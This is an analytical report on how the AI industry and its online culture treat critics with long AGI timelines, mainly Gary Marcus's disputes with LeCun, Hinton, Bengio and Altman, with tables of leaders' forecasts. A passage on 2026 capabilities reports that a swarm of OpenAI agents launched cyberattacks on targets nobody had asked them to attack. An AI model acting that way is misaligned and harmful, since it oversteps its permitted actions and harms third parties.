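# How the AI industry and its online culture receive long-timeline dissent

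## What long-timeline dissent is and how to judge its reception

The AI industry expects human-level artificial intelligence within a few years. Long-timeline dissent is the view that it is a decade or more away, or that present methods will never reach it. Dissenters include some of the people who built modern AI, as well as critics from neighbouring fields. Several complain that the industry has shut them out instead of answering them. To judge that complaint, a reader needs to know what each dissenter claimed and how much it differed from what the companies were saying at the time.

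### The vocabulary of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, but speakers set very different standards for it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) explains for a general audience. Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard, requiring every human cognitive capability, up to the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says that AGI has already arrived, but his standard is the lowest of the three. It requires only an AI that creates a briefly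 viral app worth a billion dollars, which R&D World called modest. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such AIs building Nvidia at zero.

What people count as AGI also changes over time. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that if someone had shown him the current models seven years earlier, he would probably have called them AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. A timeline, meaning a person's estimate of when AGI or some other named level of AI will arrive, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which level the person has in mind. Some leaders have moved on to predicting when superintelligence will arrive, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it in New Delhi in February 2026 as AI that would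 outdo many company heads at their jobs and the best scientists at research, according to The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026).

Most of the argument is about large language models (LLMs). An LLM learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and developers then train it further to answer questions, write code and solve problems. Scaling means improving such a model by adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that the "scaling laws" linking computing power to general ability had over a decade of evidence behind them, and that if they held for another year or two, the likely result was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, replies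 that these laws are observed trends and can run out, as Moore's law for computer chips did.

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, contrasts agents, which make decisions along the way, with chatbots, which wait for a question. On a World Economic Forum podcast in early 2026, Benjamin Larsen, who leads AI safety work there, described the underlying step as "closing the loop": the system acts, observes the result and adapts what it does next. The meaning of "agent" also varies by speaker. Some apply it to any model that can run a program, others only to something close to a hired employee.

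### Three claims that people run together

One claim is that AGI is coming, but later than the industry says. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is a clear example. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work as 2045. Someone with this view can accept everything the companies say about where the technology is heading, and even think that LLMs will lead to AGI.

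Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a separate claim about method. He said at Davos in January 2026 that LLMs will never reach humanlike intelligence. In Kahn's account, LeCun reasons that language is easy compared with the physical world, which is why models pass the bar exam while nobody has a domestic robot. He argues that to act sensibly, a system must predict the consequences of its actions, which requires a world model, a learned picture of how an environment changes, including in response to the system's own actions. He thinks text alone will not supply one. His claim is compatible with AGI arriving fairly soon by another method. Hassabis, at the same meeting, thought that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs beyond today's kind of model, and still gave it a 50% chance within the decade.

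The remaining claim is that the economy may change slowly even after superintelligent systems arrive, because they would still have to wait for factories, clinical trials and legislatures. Leaders with very short timelines accept much of this. *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) highlights his remark that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and in his June essay Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline. The claim still attracts suspicion. One segment of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview with Amodei, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, is titled "Is diffusion cope?" Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the economy, and "cope" is slang for a comforting excuse.

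In practice, people mix the claims together. After Hassabis shortened his timeline in May 2026, the engineer Srinivas Padmanabhuni objected in NDTV's *AI Surpassing Humans Debate Heats Up As Google AI Boss Tightens Timeline* that the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, cannot by itself reproduce some realistic human behaviour. Padmanabhuni added that original training data is shrinking as machine-written text spreads. Both points concern method, but Padmanabhuni used them to dispute a date. That inference is legitimate, but it also assumes that nobody will find the missing piece in time. Replies confuse the claims too. A new benchmark record is evidence of what LLMs can do, but hardly of how fast hospitals will adopt them, and telling LeCun that AGI will be here by 2029 does not address the argument about world models.

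### Why ten years counts as long

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that AGI was at least a decade away. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, called that slow for Silicon Valley, where company leaders were giving earlier dates.

| Speaker | Reported | What is to arrive | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | October 2025 | AGI | 2025 or 2026 | Roytburg |
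| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | Roytburg |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | AI that surpasses any human in any specialty | by 2030 | Roytburg |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | AGI | in 5 to 10 years | Tom's Guide |
| Amodei | January 2026 | a model at Nobel level across many fields | not far off 2026–27; a few years at most | World Economic Forum |
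| Altman | February 2026 | early superintelligence | perhaps in a couple of years | The News International |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | 2026 | AGI, still uneven | within a couple of years | R&D World |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI | 2029 or 2030 | NDTV |
| Altman | August 2026 | a system Altman would call AGI | before the end of 2026 | Infobae |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Tom's Guide |

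The shortest timelines rely on AI speeding up its own development. At Davos, Amodei explained that models good at coding and AI research would help build the next generation of models, which would speed up the generation after that. He conceded that making chips and training models take time that AI cannot fully compress, which could stretch the process to a few years. He found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

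Against this background even 2030 sounded restrained. In September 2025 Fortune (2025) described Altman's forecast as slightly less optimistic than those of other AI leaders. Hassabis, long the most cautious of the group, then moved furthest. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal profile from October 2026, reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer". He had by then stopped running DeepMind day to day and become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). A forecast of "ten years" was at the edge of Hassabis's range in late 2025, but a year later the same forecast was six or seven years outside it.

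Some of the companies' dates are tentative or loosely defined. Musk said in 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come the next year, or within two. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker, marks Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 as missed, along with Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Only five forecasts had been settled by September 2026, too few to rank anybody. When OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, that the company was about 80% of the way to AGI, he was giving an internal impression, and no scale exists to measure it. Altman has at times preferred to avoid the term AGI. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him in October 2025 offering a dated goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, instead of a definition of AGI that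 would satisfy everyone.

Outside this circle, ten years is a very short time. Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, points out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that leaders and traditional sceptics now both give timelines of roughly three to twenty years. It used to be bold to claim that human-level AI might come before 2050. Toner recalls a 2016 post that spent 8,500 words defending a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Karpathy's decade ends at about the same time, and in San Francisco that had become the pessimist's best guess.

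### What AI can do in December 2026

Older predictions have to be read against today's AI systems, which are much stronger than those that existed when the predictions were made. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's agents now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Models write most of the code at the major AI companies. Infobae recounts a demonstration, watched by TIME magazine, in which 16 OpenAI agents divided a research-level mathematical problem among themselves, solved different parts and put together a possible proof. Agents can also do serious harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that launched cyberattacks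 on targets nobody had asked them to attack. It also says that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described AI as surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". However, people still set the research priorities at OpenAI, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Models do not automatically learn from new experience, and they can lose track of what they are doing over long stretches of work.

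### Telling an answer from a brush-off

Responses to a dissenter can be judged by how they treat the argument. People engage on the merits when they restate the argument in a way the dissenter would accept as fair, then offer a counter-argument or an experiment. They can also engage by betting on stated terms or changing their minds. Marginalization lowers a dissenter's standing, access or resources without addressing the argument. Its usual signs are ridicule, talk about motives, exclusion from places where the subject is discussed, and the loss of a post or funds. Misreading is a third outcome, in which people quote the dissenter as making a stronger or different claim, and admirers do this as readily as enemies.

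In an invented example, a roboticist named Ines Falk says on a podcast that AI agents are twelve years from replacing a junior accountant, because they do not learn from last month's corrections. A researcher at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) replies that Falk has identified learning on the job as the problem, and that a file of past corrections, which the agent rereads every morning, might solve it. The researcher tests this on six months of mock accounts, finds that errors fall by half, and offers Falk a bet on the year 2029. The researcher has engaged with Falk's argument, even if the experiment turns out to be badly designed. An investor remarks that Falk sells robots and wants the money to go to robotics. This may be true, but it has no bearing on whether agents can learn from corrections. A newspaper runs the headline "AI is a dead end, says robotics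 pioneer", and thousands of Falk's admirers share it. They have misread Falk, who gave a date and a reason but did not call AI a dead end.

Then a conference drops Falk from a panel. This may be exclusion, or the organizers may have been short of time, so it shouldn't be counted as exclusion until someone finds out why. Real replies can also fit more than one category. If the lab researcher had opened with a joke about robots falling over, the joke would count as ridicule and the experiment would still count as engagement. It is therefore better to classify each thing a person did than to give the person a single label.

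Even when the facts are clear, people may have rejected a claim because it was wrong. If agents were keeping accounts unaided by 2028, people would stop consulting Falk about them, with good reason. A fall in standing is evidence of marginalization only if no adequate answer to the claim came before it. The outcome also does not settle how fairly the claim was treated. A critic who only jeered at a prediction in 2025 may have been right about it and still never have answered it.

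Another complication is that dissenters also mock their opponents and question their motives. LeCun told the Davos audience that the industry was "completely LLM-pilled", a jibe he accompanied with an argument. Fortune (2025) reported in March that many researchers saw the company leaders' forecasts as marketing spin. The incentive is real, since such forecasts help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, but it isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive, just as the investor's remark isn't evidence about accounting agents. Amodei, meanwhile, complains that Anthropic is accused of hype when it warns about risk. It is also unclear which side is the minority. Many AI researchers doubt that scaling will lead to AGI, so a view that counts as dissent inside a frontier lab can be fairly ordinary at a university. But the labs have control over jobs and computing power, so the same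 insult can do more harm to a dissenter than to a chief executive.

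## Public exchanges: Gary Marcus and the deep-learning pioneers

Gary Marcus has argued in public with the builders of modern AI since 2012. His subject is deep learning, a method of training neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the connections until the network gives the right output for each example. LLMs are one product of the method, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for developing it. Marcus came to the subject from psychology. He studied under the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker at MIT, taught at New York University and sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016. Enough of the exchange survives to check who answered whom, but much of the record consists of Marcus's own later accounts, which sometimes differ from the original documents.

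### From The New Yorker to a debate at NYU

Marcus set out his position in *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*, published in The New Yorker in November 2012, when deep learning had just beaten older methods at recognizing images. He praised it as important work with immediate uses, but thought it only one part of what an intelligent machine would need. He argued that it could not represent causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, and had no obvious way to draw logical inferences. He also expected it to struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling". A surviving copy of the article shows that his example of something better was Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show Jeopardy! with a mixture of techniques. When Marcus reprinted the passage in 2018 as evidence of his foresight, he replaced Watson with an ellipsis, and by 2022 he was listing Watson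 among AI's failed fads. The omission doesn't change his argument, but Watson was a hybrid of the kind he was recommending, so its failure is slight evidence against the recommendation.

Marcus and LeCun were friendly at first. Marcus says in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that LeCun once called him his favourite critic. In October 2017 the two debated at NYU, with the philosopher David Chalmers as moderator. Marcus opened with a list of points on which they agreed, which LeCun had approved earlier that day, and afterwards they went to dinner with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. But they already disagreed about how to improve AI. Marcus wanted it to borrow from the study of the human mind, and LeCun had little enthusiasm for the idea.

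### Ten objections and the first replies

The friendship ended on January 2, 2018, when Marcus posted *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018). The paper lists ten objections, and Marcus thought many of them came from one weakness, that networks can fill gaps between the examples they know (interpolation) but cannot carry a rule beyond them (extrapolation). He illustrated this with an experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks could copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on odd ones, returning 14 when given 15. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to output a 1 as the last digit. A person who understands the rule can apply it to any number. He concluded that networks still had this weakness twenty years later.

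Marcus cited newer evidence from other researchers. A team at the company Vicarious found that a system that played the Atari game Breakout well failed when they moved the paddle slightly or put a wall in the middle of the screen. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus also pointed to how much data the systems needed. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister between 10 and 21 years old can say at once whether they have one. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an idea from a definition.

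The other objections ranged from language to engineering. Networks treated a sentence as a flat string of words, ignoring its nested clauses. They could not infer what a text left unstated, or tell a cause from a correlation. They made no use of existing knowledge such as Newton's laws, and they assumed a world that stays the same. Nobody could see why they gave the answers they did. They were also easy to fool, which made them hard to build into anything that had to work every time. Researchers had, for example, printed a plastic turtle that a vision system classified as a rifle.

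Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", but that nobody needed to abandon it. He compared it to a power screwdriver, a useful tool but not the only one. He mainly proposed combining it with symbolic AI, the older tradition of programs that apply explicit rules. Deep learning would handle perception and the symbolic part would handle inference.

Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher, replied within a day. Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* quotes from his thread of at least ten tweets. He called Marcus's article disappointing and argued that deep networks learn internal representations as well as mappings from input to output. As an example, he said that a translation network reads a sentence, stores a representation of it and then writes it in another language, and that this worked better than any earlier symbolic system.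 He described deep learning as a new style of programming whose reusable parts researchers were still working out. His reply addressed the substance of Marcus's critique but largely left out the extrapolation problem. LeCun endorsed the reply, suggested that Marcus was confusing deep learning with supervised learning (training on examples that people have labelled), and said the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero".

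LeCun's charge of confusion is half right. Marcus discussed learning without labels at some length and denied that it was opposed to deep learning. But most of his ten objections concern systems that sort inputs into categories, and he excluded networks that generate things from his scope. He also considered LeCun's favoured idea of a system that learns from video, without labels, by predicting the next frame. Marcus saw no progress in this towards open-ended inference. That turned out to be the worst judgement in the paper, because the same method applied to text, predicting the next word, produced LLMs. It also concerned the point on which LeCun had attacked him.

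Readers outside Twitter responded to the paper more calmly. In *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018), MIT Technology Review was "tempted to agree" with it. Tsimenidis devoted *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) to Marcus's arguments and worried that success had intoxicated the research community.

### LeCun and Bengio, 2018 and 2019

The next fight began in November 2018, after Bengio called in an interview for deep learning to learn reasoning and causality. Marcus tweeted about the interview, welcoming it as a change of view. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), Marcus recounts that LeCun then accused him of hating deep learning, of having no right to criticize because he did not develop algorithms, and of having discovered its merits only that week. If this account is accurate, LeCun was responding to Marcus personally rather than to his argument. Marcus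 refuted the last charge by pointing out that he had called deep learning important in 2012.

The tweets that The Next Web reprinted at the time are milder. LeCun wrote that something was obviously missing, since deep learning existed and AGI did not. He said the interesting question was precisely what was missing, and that deep learning would be part of the solution. Marcus could have agreed with most of that. He promised to eat his hat if anyone showed him a deep network that could invent mathematics and astronomy. There were some sharp words about who was being defensive, but the reporter thought the debate was friendly. Marcus and the reporter were choosing from a week of tweets, so their accounts may both be accurate.

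Of the three pioneers, Bengio gave Marcus the most sustained hearing. The two debated in Montreal in December 2019. Both thought that current networks generalized poorly to unfamiliar situations and needed the ability to reason. They disagreed about whether reasoning required explicit symbols. Bengio preferred to extend neural networks to do it without them. The debate drew far less mockery than the Twitter exchanges and made the disagreement clearer. Two months later Marcus followed up with another long paper, *The Next Decade in AI* (2020).

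### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the essay that made Marcus notorious, came out in Nautilus on March 10, 2022. It opens with Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outdo them within five years. Marcus wrote that six years later it had not replaced a single radiologist. He thought deep learning suited jobs where a rough answer will do, such as finding a photograph of a rabbit on a phone, but was a poor choice where one error can kill. He saw the same unreliability in language models. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, a story about a thirsty person who stirs a spoonful of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

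Marcus then turned to the scaling laws, which researchers at OpenAI had published in 2020. He argued that larger models were better at predicting words, which is different from understanding. He also cited work from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent while progress faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He wrote that scaling was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", though his title mentioned a wall without that qualification.

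In the second half of the essay, Marcus argued for symbol manipulation. A symbol is a code that stands for something, and manipulating symbols means applying operations to variables whatever their values. Given x = y + 2, a program can find x for any y, including values it was never given before, which the networks of 1997 could not do with odd numbers. Marcus's main example was a 2021 competition on NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. An entry built purely on symbol manipulation beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. He suspected that it won because players can't memorize a map that keeps changing, so they have to reason about objects and how they relate.

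Marcus gave four reasons to combine deep learning with symbolic methods. Much human knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form, and relearning it all from scratch seemed foolhardy. Deep learning still struggled with arithmetic. Symbols were better suited to complex reasoning and let engineers prove that a system is correct. Neural networks were black boxes, and a hybrid might be easier to understand. Hybrids were also already succeeding. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, combined a neural network with a search method from the 1950s.

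### Jokes and answers

Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, wrote that almost the entire elite of deep learning fought back, and that several of its leaders publicly ridiculed him. The surviving wording mostly supports his account. In April 2022 Sam Altman wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". The line, as Marcus quotes it, contains no argument and names nobody, but he took himself to be the target because Altman posted it with a picture that resembled the artwork for his essay.

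According to Marcus in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, Greg Brockman posted an image that OpenAI's new picture generator, DALL-E 2, had made from the essay's title. The image showed that a deep-learning system could draw on request, but it misspelled the title, which gave Marcus's side some support. The AI researcher Joscha Bach made a meme of a stomping robot, which Marcus thought was the funniest of the memes. Elon Musk reposted it to his millions of followers two years later, and Marcus noted with some pleasure in *26 months of ridicule and failure* that Musk had spelled his name correctly.

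LeCun joked on Facebook in May 2022 that "cars with AI-powered driving assistance aren't hitting walls, or anything else either". The joke included a factual claim, which was relevant because Marcus had used driving as an example and described a Tesla that failed to recognize a person holding a stop sign. The quoted sentence gives no figures to support the claim and does not address the argument about scaling.

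Of the six men, only Hinton gave a real answer. On *The Robot Brains Podcast* (2022) on June 1, he said that anyone who thinks deep learning has hit a wall should list the things it cannot do, and that it would have done them within five years, according to a rough translation in Techlife's *Gary Marcus Publicly Yells That Hinton And Musk*. This made his claim testable by June 2027. Marcus replied in an open letter that he and Davis already had such a list, drawn up for a wager he was offering Musk. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the wager to $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, but Musk did not reply.

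Hinton comes off less well in the dispute over symbols than in the one over whether deep learning is hitting a wall. He told European leaders that investing any more in symbols would be "a huge mistake", and in a talk at Stanford in 2015 he likened them to the luminiferous aether, the medium that physicists once wrongly believed carried light. Marcus was there and heard no argument for the comparison. He wrote in 2018 that Hinton "refused to clarify" when asked, and added in 2022 that Hinton had told him to go away. Marcus is the only witness in either account.

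### LeCun's turn against language models

By the time of his own quarrel with the LLM companies, LeCun was making several of Marcus's points. In lecture slides from March 2024, he wrote that LLMs do not really reason or plan and have no common sense, and he headed one slide "Auto-Regressive LLMs Suck!" An auto-regressive model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on those before it. LeCun (2024) argues that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 500 tokens would be right less than 1% of the time. He thought this could not be fixed without a major redesign.

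The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Models that check and revise their work violate the second assumption. If the formula described OpenAI's agents, the long research tasks they now complete would be nearly impossible. LeCun's strongest technical argument of 2024 has therefore held up no better than Marcus's weaker ones.

Marcus dates LeCun's conversion to the weeks after November 2022, when ChatGPT succeeded and Meta, LeCun's employer, had withdrawn its language model Galactica after three days. Marcus wrote that LeCun had begun to "channel" him, and mentioned that some people attributed the change to sour grapes. LeCun's earlier statements do not fit that timing very well. He had written in 2018 that deep learning alone was missing something. In *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, an interview from September 2022, he argued that most current approaches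 would never lead to true intelligence. His joke about walls in May 2022 concerned AI in general, and he could consistently believe that AI was advancing and that language models were a dead end.

LeCun did begin to say so more often and more bluntly. PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence* reported him telling audiences in early 2025 that "scaling is saturating". The Decoder reported that he thought LLMs were hitting a wall because the labs were running out of text, but that AGI was several years away rather than decades. By February 2026 he had left Meta, and Gairola (2026), in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*, reported him pointing out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, while no car can teach itself to drive in that time.

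Marcus says he did not get credit for criticisms of LLMs that LeCun later made too. Both argue that LLMs lack a stable picture of the world and reason poorly, but they disagree about the remedy. LeCun wants neural networks to learn world models from experience, while Marcus wants to use symbols. It would be hard to show that LeCun got the idea from Marcus, because LeCun had his own reasons for doubting LLMs and his slides cite other researchers for the argument about accumulating errors. He does owe Marcus some acknowledgment, though, because in 2018 he dismissed as worthless Marcus's list of limits, which he later repeated himself.

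### Newton's attack and the claim of vindication

In December 2024 the journalist Casey Newton attacked Marcus in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in his newsletter, Platformer. Newton divided AI's critics into those who think it is fake and sucks and those who think it is real and dangerous. He sided with the second group and put Marcus in the first. He argued that scepticism is soothing, and that people who believe AI is about to fizzle out will not prepare for it. His point about the consequences of scepticism is serious, and it would hold even if the sceptics were right about some of the technology's faults.

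The label misdescribed Marcus. He protested that he had been warning of AI's dangers for years, and other critics objected that the division left out people who consider AI both unreliable and harmful. Marcus is plainly one of them, since unreliability is his main reason for thinking AI dangerous. He had also once appeared alongside Altman in support of strong regulation.

Two months later, Marcus declared victory in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, where he argued that pure scaling had run out and that the industry now admitted it. His strongest evidence was a statement by Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, that scaling laws are not physical laws and that some scepticism about them was healthy. The wording is very close to the 2022 essay, and Marcus complained that neither Nadella nor anyone else had credited him. But Nadella went on to recommend scaling something else, the computing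 time a model spends working on an answer. Marcus conceded that this was working "to some degree", mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results. He also admitted that he had not foreseen how good a tool like Deep Research, OpenAI's report-writing agent, would be.

The claim depends heavily on the word "pure". Marcus's main example of the view he opposed is a 2022 tweet in which Nando de Freitas of DeepMind wrote that the game was over and that it was all about scale now. Even in Marcus's shortened quotation, de Freitas goes on to list making models safer and more efficient, followed by an "[etc]". Some people did talk as if size were everything, and Marcus was right that it wasn't, but fewer of them held the strict form of the view that he refuted.

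### Marcus in 2026

Marcus's timeline has stayed long. In his March 2026 post *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he wrote that society might have "10-20 years", which he did not consider much time. He blamed people who warn that AGI is imminent for making the companies rich and the government greedy for the technology. Around the same time, he answered a Nature essay claiming that AGI had arrived. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that LLMs had solved some open mathematical problems, but argue that success on particular tasks does not amount to competence across unfamiliar ones. They also accuse the other side of lowering the definition of AGI, and the range of definitions among company leaders gives that charge some support.

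Marcus has given ground on programming. In January he told the South Korean business daily 아시아경제 (2026) that errors were still frequent even in programming. Later in the year, in a post that Twyman reproduces in *Is AI Already Conscious?*, he granted that AI had "clear value" in coding but called generative AI a net negative for society. He then began to claim the progress for his own side. In a post from about June, which traeai copied, he credited neurosymbolic AI (his name for the hybrids) with saving deep learning from the wall, and rebuked the forecaster Peter Wildeford for misunderstanding the original argument. Around September he described Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as such a hybrid because it runs code and works inside ordinary software.

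By the autumn Marcus was talking mostly about safety, so he fit Newton's two camps even less well than before. PBS News interviewed him on September 29, the day technology executives met President Trump (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) reports that a week later he predicted on television that AI would cause deaths.

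### Which claims held

Many of the specific limits described in the 2018 paper no longer hold. An LLM can use "schmister" correctly after one definition. It can also correctly answer whether sticking a pin in a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, which Marcus had given as an example of a question on which deep learning had little to offer. His 2022 claim that scaling was faltering on reasoning and common sense failed within about a year, when GPT-4 did much better on both. Marcus considers GPT-4 a huge advance, and says he had taken no position on how many more there would be. A reader of his newsletter objected that if the next model was that much better, deep learning had not hit a wall in 2022.

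His more recent list has aged faster. In a passage drafted in the summer of 2025 and published in March 2026, he wrote that he was hard-pressed to name any domain where LLMs act without human intervention. He saw no sign of them competing with scientists and engineers except in menial work such as autocompleting code. Both statements look dated beside the coding and research agents of 2026, even though people still step in often. But he predicted only that the field would not solve every problem on the list within two to three years. That period ends in 2028 at the latest, so the prediction is still open. His 2018 prediction about mathematics also looks less secure, although solving open problems is a lesser achievement than inventing mathematics.

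Marcus was right about the radiologists. Hinton's five years ran out in 2021, and Hinton has since acknowledged the mistake. Marcus was also right that networks would remain hard to interpret and that their answers would not be fully trustworthy, though both problems have shrunk since 2018. And he was right that developers would need more than size. They added training in step-by-step reasoning and gave models tools. Nobody will now find out whether a bigger model without these additions would have reached AGI, because no company has a reason to build one.

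The claim about hybrids is harder to judge. By the essay's definition, a model that runs a program is manipulating symbols, and Marcus had already counted AlphaGo as a hybrid in 2022, so he hasn't changed the definition to suit the outcome. But the definition is very broad, since he also wrote that virtually all software works by symbol manipulation, which would make almost any AI product a hybrid. The division of labour also differs from the one he proposed in 2018, with deep learning for perception and symbols for inference. In a programming agent, the neural network identifies the problem, plans the solution and writes the program, and the symbolic part runs it. The success of such agents supports Marcus's insistence that tools would matter, but it is also evidence that neural networks can do much of the abstract reasoning for which he thought symbols were necessary. His prediction that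 deep learning would prove "only a tiny part" of trustworthy AI looks wrong so far.

### Marcus's own conduct

Marcus objects when people discuss the critic instead of the criticism, but he does it too. In the 2022 essay, he attributes Hinton's rejection of symbols to "a sort of historical grudge" and speculates that success or old slights had soured him. In June 2025 Marcus asked whether Altman was doing the same as Elizabeth Holmes, who ran the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos, and posted a picture of Altman's head on her portrait. Altman answered, "Can't tell if he is a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest". He added that OpenAI had hundreds of millions of happy users, which is an argument about usefulness, not AGI. Wilkins reports both sides of the exchange in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*. When Marcus retold it later that year in *Things are so desperate at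 OpenAI*, he said Altman had called him a troll in response to his warnings about scaling, and did not mention the Holmes picture in that explanation.

He can also overstate how much others agree with him. In November 2023 he announced that Altman had "gone full Gary Marcus", because Altman had told an audience in Cambridge that AGI would need another breakthrough. Readers supplied more of the transcript, in which Altman said that language models still had a long way to climb. Marcus conceded in the comments that Altman was "not really full Gary Marcus", but kept the headline. In a 2025 interview with Communications of the ACM he said he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in the 2022 essay. But his own 2018 paper opens with a quotation from François Chollet, then at Google, saying that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech, so at most Marcus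 was early in applying the phrase to LLMs.

Marcus's self-assessments are lenient. In March 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental*, he reviewed the essay claim by claim and marked every claim as true, pending or open. In one entry he wrote that self-driving cars had no commercial rollout, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in San Francisco. Still, he published the list and said he would soften the essay's title. Few of the people who laughed at the essay have reviewed what they wrote themselves.

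### What a quarrel between famous people can show

The exchange shows that the heads of leading AI companies were willing to mock a critic in public, sometimes instead of answering him. OpenAI's staff also had a grumpy emoji with Marcus's face, Stephan reports in *Investoren werden sehr viel Geld verlieren*, which adds that prominent people in the industry were coming round to his doubts. An employee who privately shared those doubts might well have noticed the emoji and kept quiet. Ridicule from company leaders could plausibly have that effect, but the exchange provides no evidence of it.

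Marcus is a poor case for studying exclusion. He did not need a laboratory's computers or salary, and throughout the years of mockery he had access to Nature, national television and a large readership. He may have gained from the attention. The sample of replies is also skewed, because people repeat a joke by Altman and forget ten tweets by Dietterich about representations. Marcus estimates that hundreds of people on Twitter loved the 2022 essay and thousands hated it, and he thinks most had read only the title.

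A better test would be to examine how the field treated the researchers Marcus relied on. Jia, Liang and Chollet, along with Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, reported many of the same weaknesses from inside the field, in experiments that others could repeat, and without claiming that deep learning was hitting a wall. If reviewers and employers treated them well, the hostility to Marcus probably had more to do with his broad conclusions, his manner or his being an outsider than with any unwillingness to discuss what deep learning could not do.

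## Online reaction: Andrej Karpathy's "decade of agents"

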